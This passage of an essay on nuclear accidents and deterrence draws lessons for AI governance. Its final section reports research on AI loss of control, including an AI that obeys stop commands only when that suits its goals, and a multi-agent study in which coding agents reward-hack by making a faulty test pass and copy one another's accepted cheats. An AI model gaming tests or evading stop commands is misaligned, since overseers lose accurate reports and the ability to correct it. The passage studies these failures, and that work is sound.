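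Leveson (2019), in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, describes a pilot who followed orders to aim at the aircraft ahead and fire a dummy missile as a test. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software, which was designed to select a missile in a better position, fired a live one instead. A second copy of the software would have done the same.

On this view, safety is a problem of control. Somebody has to identify the conditions that must never occur, assign a person or device to prevent each one, and make sure that whoever is responsible gets accurate information about what is happening. The system includes regulators and managers as well as switches. The false alarms caused by test data fit this description. The tape and the screens worked correctly, but nothing kept simulated data apart from real data. Moving the tests to a separate site removed the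 connection between the two without adding another layer of checks.

The redesigned warheads also support Leveson's argument. She praises their simple mechanical approach, which she describes as isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. These correspond to the metal barrier, the unique signal and the weak link. But she goes too far when she credits this approach with the outcome at Palomares and Thule, because the bombs in those crashes had older safeguards.

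Owners of nuclear weapons can also follow this advice only so far. Dulac and colleagues say that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals. But if the goal is to launch missiles before an enemy's missiles land, it requires acting within a short time. To remove that time pressure, the owner would have to change the plan, a decision on which an engineer can only advise.

### Ding and the software contract

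Jeffrey Ding, who also studied the sharing of coded locks, argues in *Machine Failing* (2024) that both older theories concentrate on what military organisations do with a system once they have it, although most decisions that affect safety come much earlier. One study of military aviation mishaps put the share of these decisions made at the concept stage at 70 to 90 percent. American military software has usually followed the "waterfall" model, in which officials fix the requirements, a contractor builds the system, and its users try it only near the end, when major changes are too expensive.

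Ding tests this on four cases. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them, although their system had recorded that it was climbing. The display showed altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so operators had to work that out by comparing readings during combat. In the 1970s an engineer with combat experience had argued unsuccessfully for an indicator that would show this. In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air defence missiles shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq, killing three aircrew. Exercises had already shown the system was poor at telling friend from foe.

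The destroyer *John S. McCain* hit a tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. Its touch-screen steering had confused the crew, and the Navy's specialists in designing equipment for human use had not helped modernise it. Ding's fourth case was a success: during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, Air Force programmers who worked closely with users repaired overloaded flight-planning software within 12 hours.

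These cases count against Perrow in one respect, because people had noticed several of the faults beforehand and could have corrected them. They also count against the idea that better crews would prevent such accidents, since training cannot fix a bad display. But each accident had many causes, as Ding acknowledges. The *Vincennes* crew had four minutes and one of the most complicated weapon systems then in use, which are the conditions Perrow would have looked for. The Kabul case covers a single 17-day operation, in which a mistake would have sent an aircraft to the wrong airport rather than started a war.

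None of the four involved nuclear weapons, but the alarms of June 1980 fit Ding's argument because they exposed poor design choices at NORAD. Ding favours building software in short cycles with constant feedback from users, though Ding adds that this may not suit nuclear command and control. Leveson calls it nonsense to build a safety-critical system before working out what it must do, and would rather keep software out of the most critical functions. The two could probably agree that operators should help write the requirements before anyone writes the code.

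### What thirty-two accidents can show

All of these critics have to explain why no accident has ever caused a nuclear explosion. The official American list has 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980. If each had the same independent chance *p* of causing a nuclear explosion, the chance of getting through all 32 without one would be (1 − *p*)³².

| Chance of a detonation in each accident | Chance of no detonation in 32 |
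|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.997% |
| 1% | 72% |
| 5% | 19% |
| 9% | 5% |

Statisticians usually reject a value of *p* if it would make the observed record less than 5% likely. Here that rules out, at 95% confidence, a risk above about 9% per accident, or one in eleven. The real risk may have been far lower, but the record is too short to show that. Suppose an official initially considered a risk of one in a million and a risk of one in a hundred equally likely. After 32 accidents without a detonation, the probability of the lower risk would have risen only from 50% to about 58%.

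The limit also depends on what one counts. Blair mentions a document, found by Schlosser, that lists at least 1,200 American weapons involved in incidents between 1950 and 1968. He says these included thirty-two serious accidents, the same number as the official list gives for a longer period. Bennett, in a study of the historical risks of nuclear use, counts thirteen close calls with accidental or unauthorised detonation. The upper limit is about 21% with thirteen cases and about 0.25% with 1,200, but many of the incidents in the larger count were probably too minor to test a weapon's safeguards at all.

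Even the 9% figure depends on treating the 32 accidents as alike, but some of the earliest involved bombs without their nuclear cores and so did not test the safeguards at all. If that were true of half the 32, the upper limit on the risk for the other half would rise to about 17%. If only four accidents had seriously tested the safeguards, as Goldsboro did, the record would be compatible with a risk of up to 53% in accidents of that kind. The average risk over all 32 would still be below 9%, but that average is of little use because it combines accidents as different as a bomb falling off a trolley and a bomber breaking up in the air.

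The accidents may not have been independent either. If several weapons shared a hidden flaw, or the same safeguard saved them for the same reason, then we learn less from 32 accidents than we would from 32 separate tests.

False warnings raise the same problem. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of twenty incidents had a one-in-100 chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving them all would be 82%, about the same as for one round of Russian roulette. The one-in-100 figure is illustrative, since nobody knows the real one. Survivorship bias also affects the record of false warnings, though not the count of weapons accidents. An explosion in North Carolina would have left plenty of people to record it, but a full nuclear war might not have, so anyone able to study the record was always likely to find that war had not happened.

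Sagan thought that people who believe nuclear weapons can be managed safely for ever should have to prove it. As Borrie quotes him, they should not "simply refer back to a perfect safety record that never really existed". The arithmetic supports him on the burden of proof, but it does not show that a disaster was likely. We can also infer very little from it about the weapons in service now, because nearly all of the 32 accidents happened to weapons without modern safety devices.

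## Did deterrence depend on control, or on the risk of losing it?

Through all the crashes and false alarms, the United States and the Soviet Union never went to war with each other. Officials credited deterrence, which they said rested on firm control of the weapons. Some critics think control was much weaker than officials claimed and that peace held for other reasons. Others think weak control helped keep the peace, because each side feared what might happen by mistake.

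### The official account

In the official account, which Blair goes on to criticise, each superpower had forces that could survive an attack, and its leader controlled them firmly. The order to retaliate would get through, and nobody but the leader could fire the weapons, so a state could expect retaliation if it attacked and safety if it held back. Officials called the risk of accidental or unauthorised use negligible.

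Even if all this were true, the threat would be hard to believe, because a leader with perfect control of the weapons could choose not to use them. Retaliation cannot undo an attack, and it may bring a second one. The threat is even less believable when the victim is an ally. President Charles de Gaulle of France doubted that the United States would trade New York for Paris.

Blair, who doubts that either side's command system would have survived an attack, calls the official account a fiction. General Lee Butler, who commanded the American strategic forces as the Cold War ended, recalled that policy assumed the country could absorb a first wave of attacks, but that "at the operational level it was never accepted." Blair also credits Schlosser with showing that planners quietly aimed many weapons at the suburbs of Soviet cities, so a president could not have spared the cities.

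This evidence casts more doubt on the official account of control than on deterrence. A rival acts on what it believes, and Blair writes that both sides closely guarded the fragility of their command systems. If Soviet leaders thought the United States would probably retaliate, they had a reason to hold back whether or not the order to retaliate would have got through. But the secrecy was incomplete, since the United States kept Titan II missiles partly to destroy Soviet command bunkers.

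A rival that discovers such a weakness may try to exploit it. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) cites war games in which military officers, officials and academics played out a crisis. Many players who could hack the enemy's nuclear command system did so, and in one scenario between 11% and 21% of the groups with this ability launched a nuclear attack. The players risked nothing real, so the percentages are weak evidence of how actual leaders would behave, but the games suggest that a visibly weak command system would tempt a rival.

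### Schelling's threat that leaves something to chance

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling had already offered a way to make threats believable. In the chapter *Randomization of Promises and Threats* (Schelling, 1980) and the one after it, he examines threats that the threatener would never choose to carry out.

In one of his examples, a hitchhiker pulls a gun on a driver. The driver floors the accelerator and threatens to kill them both unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The hitchhiker would not believe a threat to crash on purpose. But at high speed the car may crash even if the driver doesn't want it to, and the danger will end only if the hitchhiker complies. The threat depends on a speed at which a crash is possible but not certain. If the car were completely safe below sixty miles an hour and certain to skid at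 sixty, the driver would never reach sixty, and the hitchhiker would know it.

Schelling thought nuclear crises worked similarly. When the Soviet Union behaved aggressively, tension rose and American forces went on alert, which made a false alarm, a panic or a misreading of intentions more likely to start a war. For the threat to work, Soviet leaders did not have to believe that an American president would deliberately choose war, because the outcome was "not altogether under the threatener's control". Schelling compared the Western troops in Europe to a series of trip wires, each attached to a chance mechanism, so that the daily risk of general war increased as an enemy moved from one wire to the next.

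Such a threat is also less dangerous for the state making it if it fails to deter. A state that has threatened certain war must then either fight or lose its credibility, whereas one that has threatened a one-in-twenty chance of war can carry out its threat and will probably still avoid war. Avoiding war this way doesn't discredit the threat, since somebody who survives a round of Russian roulette has no reason to think the game is safe.

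Schelling wrote that as a general rule one wants to keep the likelihood of inadvertent war to a minimum, and he worked out how the risk of an accident limits which threats are worth making. He modeled the threat as a guard dog that bites some innocent passers-by, and bites more of them the fiercer it is with intruders. Let *π* be the chance that the threat is carried out if the rival defies it, and *απ* the chance that it is carried out by accident even if the rival complies. The rival gains 1 by defying without punishment and loses *X* in a disaster. The threatener gains 1 if the rival complies and loses *Y* in a disaster. All other outcomes count as zero.

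The threat works only if *π* > 1/(1 + *X*), and it is worth the risk to the threatener only if *π* < 1/(*α*(1 + *Y*)). Suppose *X* is 9 and *Y* is 19. The chance of punishment must then exceed 10%. If accidents are a fifth as likely as deliberate punishment, any threat between 10% and 25% is worth making, and the best is just above 10%. If accidents are half as likely, the upper limit falls to 10%, so no threat is worth making.

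How long the risk lasts also matters. The hitchhiker's driver has to speed for only a few seconds. Schelling considered a threat that exposes both sides to a 1% risk of disaster for each week that the rival refuses to comply, and said it makes sense only if the rival can comply fairly soon. The cumulative risk is about 10% after ten weeks and 41% after a year. American bombers flew on airborne alert for more than nine years, whether or not there was a crisis. The Goldsboro crash therefore does not fit his theory well. The Soviets did nothing to cause it and could not have averted it by making concessions, and the details that might have frightened their leaders stayed secret.

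### Chance and choice

The deterrence theorist Robert Powell argued that Schelling's mechanism should disappear if both sides' forces can survive an attack and their leaders stay in control. Limited actions would then stay limited, because escalating further would be irrational. Only an accident or an irrational act could leave anything to chance.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), the political scientists Pauly and McDermott reply that chance events and human choices occur together. During the Cuban missile crisis, an American U-2 spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake, and forces in Cuba shot down another U-2 without Moscow's permission. Kennedy and Khrushchev had to choose how to respond to events that neither had chosen. Pauly and McDermott trace the risk in such crises to accidents and to leaders losing control of themselves or of others. A threat has force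 because an opponent cannot be sure what a frightened or humiliated leader will do.

They complain that Schelling's theory "discounts humans". This is a little unfair, since he listed "somebody's panic, madness, or mischief" among the possible causes of inadvertent war. But they are right that most of the ways a nuclear war could start still involve somebody's decision. Predelegation does not change this, though it may move the decision from a president to a general.

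### When a rival has reason to comply

A simple model helps in comparing these arguments. It is an illustration, and nobody can measure the numbers in it. Suppose a rival is considering an aggressive move. Giving it up would cost the rival *C*, and a nuclear attack would cost it *D*. The chance of suffering such an attack is *q* if the rival defies the threat and *r* if it complies. Defying then has an expected cost of *qD*, and complying costs *C* + *rD*. The rival complies if

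*C* < (*q* − *r*)*D*.

The table takes *C* as 50 throughout.

| Situation | *D* | *q* | *r* | (*q* − *r*)*D* | Does the rival comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint is nearly safe | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 190 | Yes |
| Restraint is nearly as dangerous as defiance | 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 40 | No |
| Careless handling adds 0.10 to both risks | 1,000 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 190 | Yes |
| Retaliation is unlikely but far more destructive | 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 100 | Yes |

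With *q* at 0.20, deterrence holds until *r* reaches 0.15. Deterrence can therefore work despite some risk of accidental attack, as long as the danger still depends enough on what the rival does. In the second row, the rival gives up something it wants and gets very little safety in return.

The third row matters most for judging the historical record. The rival has as much reason to comply as in the first row, but is eleven times as likely to be attacked if it does. A state can deter successfully with badly controlled weapons, so a long peace is poor evidence that control was good.

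The danger from nuclear weapons can also remain after the hostility that was meant to justify it has faded. In 2013 the general responsible for the US Air Force's nuclear weapons told Schlosser that a Russian nuclear attack was so unlikely that it was "hardly worth discussing", and that an accident was the greatest risk to the force. In 2014 Blair pointed out that hundreds of land-based missiles could still be launched within two minutes. Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin had agreed in the 1990s to stop targeting each other's countries, but this had not made the launch procedures take any longer.

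The rival acts on its own estimates of *q* and *r*, which may be badly wrong. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm what they already believed about American aggressiveness. This bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during NATO's Able Archer exercise. In the model's terms, Soviet leaders overestimated *r*, which made restraint look less worthwhile.

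The model leaves out the option that worried Blair most, in which a rival that expects war attacks first, hoping to destroy enough of the other side's weapons to reduce *D*.

### Waltz's caution and Sagan's organisations

Waltz, Sagan's opponent in their long debate on proliferation, thought deterrence needed neither tight control nor a deliberate competition in risk. In the 1981 paper that began the debate, also called *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, he contrasted nuclear crises with the start of the Crimean War in 1853 and 1854, when Britain and France blundered into war with little information because they expected an easy victory. Waltz argued that nuclear weapons make states "exceedingly cautious" because leaders can see that they might lose everything. In his view, leaders don't have to be brilliant calculators to be deterred, as long as they care about such losses.

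The National Interest's *Waltzing to Armageddon?* quotes Waltz's view that "not much is required to deter", since even a low probability of devastating retaliation is enough. The last row of the model's table supports him, since a gap of one percentage point between *q* and *r* is sufficient when the damage is ten times as great. This is a good answer to Blair, because a rival can be deterred without thinking retaliation certain, or even likely. But in the same row, if the chance of accidental attack is 1%, the expected damage to a compliant rival is 100, twice the value of what it gave up. The scale of nuclear damage may make deterrence easy and also make accidents intolerable.

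Sagan's reply, in the chapter *More Will Be Worse*, begins with three requirements for deterrence. A state must not attack a rival that is still building its first weapons. Both sides need forces that can survive an attack, and neither arsenal may be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. Waltz expects states to meet these requirements because it is in their interest. In a later debate with Waltz, published as *A nuclear Iran*, Sagan objected that nuclear weapons are managed by "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations", not by states.

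Large organisations follow routines, often settle for the first acceptable option and can lose sight of their purpose while pursuing a narrow target. Sagan also thinks military officers are more inclined than civilians to favour preventive war. They are trained to define victory in military terms, they like offensive plans that let them choose the time and place, and they tend to see the aftermath of war as the politicians' problem. A rival that knows such officers have influence has reason to doubt that restraint will protect it.

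Waltz and Sagan are partly answering different questions. Fear of catastrophe affects what leaders decide. Waltz had in mind the kind of caution Kennedy showed when he ordered that the Jupiter missiles in Turkey be destroyed rather than fired without permission. But leaders' fear could not have stopped a faulty 46-cent chip from producing a false warning of an attack, and could only have made the people who read the warning slower to believe it.

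Caution is not guaranteed either. In 1999 Pakistan sent troops into the Kargil area of Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping that its nuclear weapons would make India accept the new position, and the two countries fought a war over it. Waltz could answer that the war stayed small. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many leaders of newer nuclear powers face few institutional limits, so their personal biases have more effect. These biases include overconfidence and the planning fallacy, which is underestimating how long or difficult a task will be. Even a leader who is very concerned about the damage a war would do can misjudge how likely that damage is.

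### What luck adds

The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks that histories of nuclear weapons leave out luck. In a podcast from Columbia University (2022), he said that in key instances something beyond anyone's control prevented an unwanted nuclear explosion, yet people take the absence of such explosions as proof of "complete and perfect control". CORDIS's *The nuclear gamble*, a European Union account of his research, describes cases in which a technical failure or a breach of the rules averted disaster. A Pentagon duty officer may have committed such a breach in October 1979 by keeping a false alarm from senior officials.

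Luck in this sense differs from the chance in Schelling's theory, where the rival can see the danger and reduce it by backing down. The false alarm at Moorestown in 1962 ended only when nothing exploded in Florida, not through any threat, concession or safeguard.

McNamara said that both sides had "lucked out" in the Cuban missile crisis. In *Luck in war*, Hatfield contrasts this with the view of another defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, that resolve and courage won the Cold War. The two claims are compatible, because Rumsfeld was explaining how the Cold War was won, while McNamara was explaining why war did not break out in October 1962. Hatfield concludes that luck helped to settle the crisis.

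Calling an escape lucky can explain little, because every safeguard works only with some probability. It is more useful to ask whether the same arrangement would probably work again. The separate sensor data that exposed NORAD's false attack in November 1979 probably would. Waiting to see whether a warhead exploded in Florida, as in the Moorestown case, would not help a president who meant to launch on warning. Pelopidas is persuasive about the role of luck in escapes like Moorestown, though nobody can say how large a part it played overall. In *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017), he also argues that overconfidence in our ability to control nuclear weapons is itself a danger, and finds some of its sources especially strong in France.

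### The kinds of control that deterrence needs

Control of nuclear weapons can mean that they do not go off by accident, that nobody uses them without authorization, that leaders base their decisions on accurate information, or that leaders can refrain from using them. Deterrence depends on some of these more than others.

Deterrence depends little on protecting weapons from accidental detonation. The weaknesses of the Mark 39 bomb put North Carolina in danger, but they gave the Soviet Union no obvious reason either to attack or to hold back. The exception, which Carlson and McNamara feared, is an accidental explosion that somebody mistakes for an attack.

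Some protection against unauthorised use is essential, because a rival gains little from restraint if a rogue officer may fire at it anyway. But too much protection can weaken the threat. If only the president can unlock the weapons, killing the president may prevent retaliation, which lowers *q*. Predelegation raises both *q* and *r*, so it strengthens deterrence only if it raises *q* by more.

Accurate information matters most, because the danger can depend on the rival's conduct only if somebody perceives that conduct correctly. A false warning may lead to retaliation against a rival for an attack it never made, and if leaders could not tell false warnings from real ones, *q* and *r* would be nearly the same.

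The hitchhiker has no reason to throw the gun away unless the driver can then slow down, and leaders likewise have to be able to take their forces off alert once a rival backs down. But deterrence works better if the rival doubts that those leaders would sensibly decide not to retaliate after an attack. Launch on warning exploits that doubt but makes it harder to hold back when the warning is false.

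A state can therefore deter a rival without perfect control over each weapon, as long as it can make what happens to the rival depend on what the rival does. Protecting the people who live near the weapons requires much more control than deterrence does.

### Giving up control on purpose

If uncertain control can make a threat more believable, a state might try to gain an advantage by giving up some control. Schelling imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel that spins once a day and may start a total war. Its owner tells the enemy that nothing can stop the box until the enemy complies. Schelling added that a more automatic mechanism might be less risky, because the enemy would have less reason to prolong the crisis by testing the owner's resolve.

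Schwartz and Horowitz tested a modern version of this idea on people in Britain. Their scenario is set in 2030, when Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member, and President Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against the Russian forces there. Everyone first read a version with an ambiguous warning, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO ignored it. Some were told that Putin would decide whether to launch, and the others that an AI system would launch automatically if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack.

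The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 members of the public. After the ambiguous warning, 35% thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and this rose to 56% after an explicit threat of either kind. Support for crossing the line fell from 54% to 45%. People who read the automated version of the threat put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Of the first group, 20% strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9% of the second group.

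The wording may have exaggerated the difference, because the automated version stated that a computer would make the final decision. A second experiment, with about 1,060 people, dropped that sentence. Automation still made the threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to cross the line was no longer statistically significant.

In October 2024 the researchers gave the milder wording to 117 members of Parliament, each of whom read both explicit threats in random order.

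| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, not automated | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance of accidental Russian nuclear use | – | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line under the automated threat than under the other explicit threat. Yet they did not find the automated threat significantly more believable or significantly more likely to cause an accident. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

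Neither result fits the compliance model neatly. In the first experiment, automation raised the public's estimate of the risk of nuclear use after defiance by about 12 points, and of accidental use by more than 13. The gap between *q* and *r* did not grow, so under the model automation should not have made people more willing to comply. Perhaps they gave more weight to the danger of defying Putin than to the danger that would remain if they complied. If real leaders reason in the same way, a state could gain from a reckless threat even though it made restraint less safe. In this experiment, explicit threats of either kind also worked against the threatener by increasing support for military spending.

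These were answers to a survey, given when no city was at risk. The scenario also stated that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would have to prove this to an enemy with every reason to suspect a bluff. The Soviet Perimeter system may have reassured Soviet leaders, but it could not have frightened Americans who had never heard of it. Blair described it in *The New York Times* only in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union dissolved.

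## Applying the nuclear record to AI systems, 2018 to 2026

The automated launch system in Schwartz and Horowitz's survey was hypothetical, but researchers had already spent several years drawing lessons for real AI from nuclear history. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do this. Critics of the analogy object that AI has countless uses while a nuclear weapon has one, that private companies build most AI, and that software is harder to detect than a missile silo. Hatz replies that a comparison can help even where it fails, by showing that a nuclear remedy would not work for AI. Almost any comparison would be useful by that standard, so it seems better to judge each borrowed idea separately.

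### Normal accidents in software

Perrow's theory holds that complex, tightly coupled systems produce accidents however careful their staff. Maas (2018) applied it to AI in *Regulating for ‘normal AI accidents’*, arguing that many AI applications might be even more prone to such accidents than nuclear power or aviation. Nobody can fully trace how a neural network reaches its output, so after a failure it may be unclear whether the cause was a faulty sensor, biased training data or an attacker. Many of these systems also act faster than a supervisor can intervene. Maas expected some safeguards to make matters worse, because monitoring software and automatic cut-offs can themselves fail unnoticed, and operators who trust them may take more risks.

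Maas allowed for exceptions. When a court uses an AI's risk score in sentencing, slow human institutions carry out the decision and have time to catch errors. In healthcare, everyone involved wants safety and has reason to share lessons from accidents. Neither protection applies on a battlefield. Maas also doubted that operators would learn much from near misses, because they might not notice them. The Goldsboro crash was obvious because it left two hydrogen bombs in a field, but a program that reaches an acceptable answer through a flawed process may look like a success.

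Leveson, who treats accidents as failures of control, offers a more practical method. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies it to situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. The analyst first draws the control loop, in which a person sends commands to the system and receives information about what it is doing, and then considers four ways a command can be unsafe. The person may fail to give it when it is needed, give it when it is not needed, give it at the wrong time, or keep it in force for too long or too short a time. In June 1980, for example, SAC ordered its bombers' engines started when there was no need.

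Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be especially hard to prevent because AI can work much faster than its supervisors. If an AI takes one action a second and its supervisor needs five minutes to understand a problem, the AI will have taken 300 more actions before anyone tries to stop it. One of their worked examples is an AI that obeys a stop command only when this suits its own goals, but they leave open whether the method can cope with AI far more capable than people. They add that an analyst's failure to find any workable way to control a proposed system is a reason not to build it.

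Maas was writing mainly about programs that did one narrow task. The theory fits current AI agents better, which plan tasks and carry them out with software tools and little human direction. Their reasoning is opaque, they can affect one another through shared files and messages, and a large group may consist of copies of one model, all with the same flaws. They are tightly coupled when each builds on the others' work before a person has read it. But their owner can often loosen this coupling by holding work back for review, restoring an earlier version or starting again with a fresh copy, which has no equivalent for a missile in flight.

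### How cheating spreads among agents

Barrett and colleagues left out interactions among several agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied these interactions in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade tampering with the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. This is a form of reward hacking, which means earning a good score by exploiting flaws in the grading.

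Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a record of its teammates' previous submissions, which labelled code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

These figures weaken the case for using several agents as safeguards against one another. If three agents each cheated independently 7% of the time, all three would cheat on about one such problem in 2,900. But if the record showed the first agent's cheat as accepted, and each later agent then cheated 94% of the time, all three would cheat on about one problem in 16, or 180 times as often. The shared record can make the agents fail together, just as a shared cable can close several of a bomb's switches at once.

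The software that checked the code worked as its designer intended, accepting whatever passed the tests. The problem came from combining it with a bad test and a shared record. Leveson would recognise this as an accident in which no part failed. The instructions also contributed. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of the team agents cheated, and Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Of the agents working alone who read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read the sentence.

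Catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only one cheat out of 172, but the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them cheated. In another, 96% of agents copied a cheat that the record showed as accepted. The share fell to 68% when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the cheater. Vaid thinks agents treat the "accepted" label mainly as permission. The label clearly matters, but even a rejected cheat shows other agents how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which may explain why so many copied it.

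Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours, and planted one cheater in each network. No labels appeared. On the first problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share after three rounds was 12%.

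Some of these results support the prediction that loosening a system reduces its accidents. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, even though the record was now empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen a cheat. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared, at 39% against 32%. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents that went on to a second problem cheated on it.

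Other results suggest that such accidents are not inevitable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so a better component prevented the accident without any change to the system. But Vaid mentions another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem that no agent could complete honestly. The experiments therefore show how easily cheating can spread, but not how often it starts in ordinary work.

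### What governments have promised

Governments have mostly dealt with these risks in nuclear command by promising to keep people in charge, though the promises differ in scope and formality. Lin (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody has seriously proposed letting a computer decide on a launch. Soviet leaders did consider automatic launch before rejecting it, but no government is known to favour it now.

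| Promise | Form | What people must control or take part in |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Policy document | All actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions |
| France, Britain and the United States, 2022 | Working paper for a treaty conference | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Published statements | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
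| US defence act for fiscal 2025 | Statement of policy in a statute | Carrying out the president's nuclear decisions |
| Trump and Xi, November 2026 | An American official's account | Military decisions that use AI |

Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima on 16 November 2024. The White House statement, quoted in Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, affirmed "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". A Chinese account quoted by Lin added the words "instead of AI". According to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, the two countries had never agreed on this before, and China had reportedly resisted nuclear arms talks for months. Shanahan, an American lieutenant general, notes in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that the agreement is not binding. He adds that the 2022 working paper does not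 mention AI, and that the United States removed a similar promise about nuclear weapons from the final text of its declaration on military AI.

Biden signed the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2025 on 23 December 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Defense Policy Bill Sets Stage for Nuclear Expansion*. Section 1638, which appears in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, makes it American policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three safeguards: the working of the weapons, the checking of messages from command authorities, and "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions. The section sets no penalty and requires no tests or reports. *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, by Encode, a campaign group that helped to draft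 the section, calls it the first American policy on AI in nuclear command, although the Pentagon had promised a human "in the loop" two years earlier.

Section 1638 protects the steps after a president decides, but it does not mention the information behind the decision. An AI could give the president a false warning, and people could then carry out the resulting order with every "positive human action" in place. Davis made a similar complaint about nuclear command in general. The older American promise also covered actions critical to "informing" the decision.

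The latest understanding is broader but much less formal. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC on 20 November 2026 that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", since it could describe an officer who approves whatever the AI recommends.

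### What the person in the loop can see

Lin describes a chain of command in which AI handles everything from the satellite data to a confident recommendation for the national leader. The chain satisfies most of the promises because a human makes the final decision, but that person knows only what the AI has reported. People also tend to defer to computers (automation bias). Lin therefore prefers the phrase "meaningful human control", which at least leads people to ask what the human is supposed to do.

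Lin argues that an AI combining all the warning data in November 1979 would almost certainly have mistaken the simulated attack for a real one. This seems too strong. The sensors had detected no missiles, and officers receiving data directly from them exposed the false alarm. An AI with the same direct data might also have noticed, but one reading only NORAD's processed output would have had no way to tell, and neither would a person relying on it.

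Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest that governments promise to keep the risk of an accidental nuclear launch below one in ten million a year, with or without AI, instead of promising to follow a procedure. The idea comes from nuclear power, where American regulators in 1986 set a limit of one large radioactive release per million years of reactor operation. Engineers would estimate the risk with an event tree, starting with an error such as a false report of missiles and multiplying the chances that each later safeguard fails to stop it.

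Suppose, for illustration, that an AI produces a convincing false warning once every ten years. An automatic check misses one such warning in 100, and officers who examine the original sensor data miss one in 100 of the rest. The chance that a false warning reaches the president is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 100,000 a year. To meet the limit of one in 10 million a year, the president would have to reject 99 of every 100 such warnings. If the officers can see only the AI's summary and miss half the errors, the chance rises to one in 2,000 a year, and the president could accept no more than one false warning in 5,000. Both arrangements would fulfill a promise to keep a human in the loop, but the second makes the numerical limit much harder to meet.

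No government could confirm from experience that it had met the limit. Some eighty years without an accidental nuclear launch rule out, at 95% confidence, only a yearly risk above about 3.7%, which is some 370,000 times the proposed limit. The estimate would therefore have to come from the event tree, and Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods handle human and organisational failures poorly. Sandia's reassuring 1959 figure left out human error for much the same reason. Saltini and Pan also accept that the risk may prove impossible to calculate with confidence, but say the attempt would still show how little a promise of human control guarantees. This is a fair reason to attempt the calculation, but it gives less support to the number itself.

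### Uses that might reduce the risk

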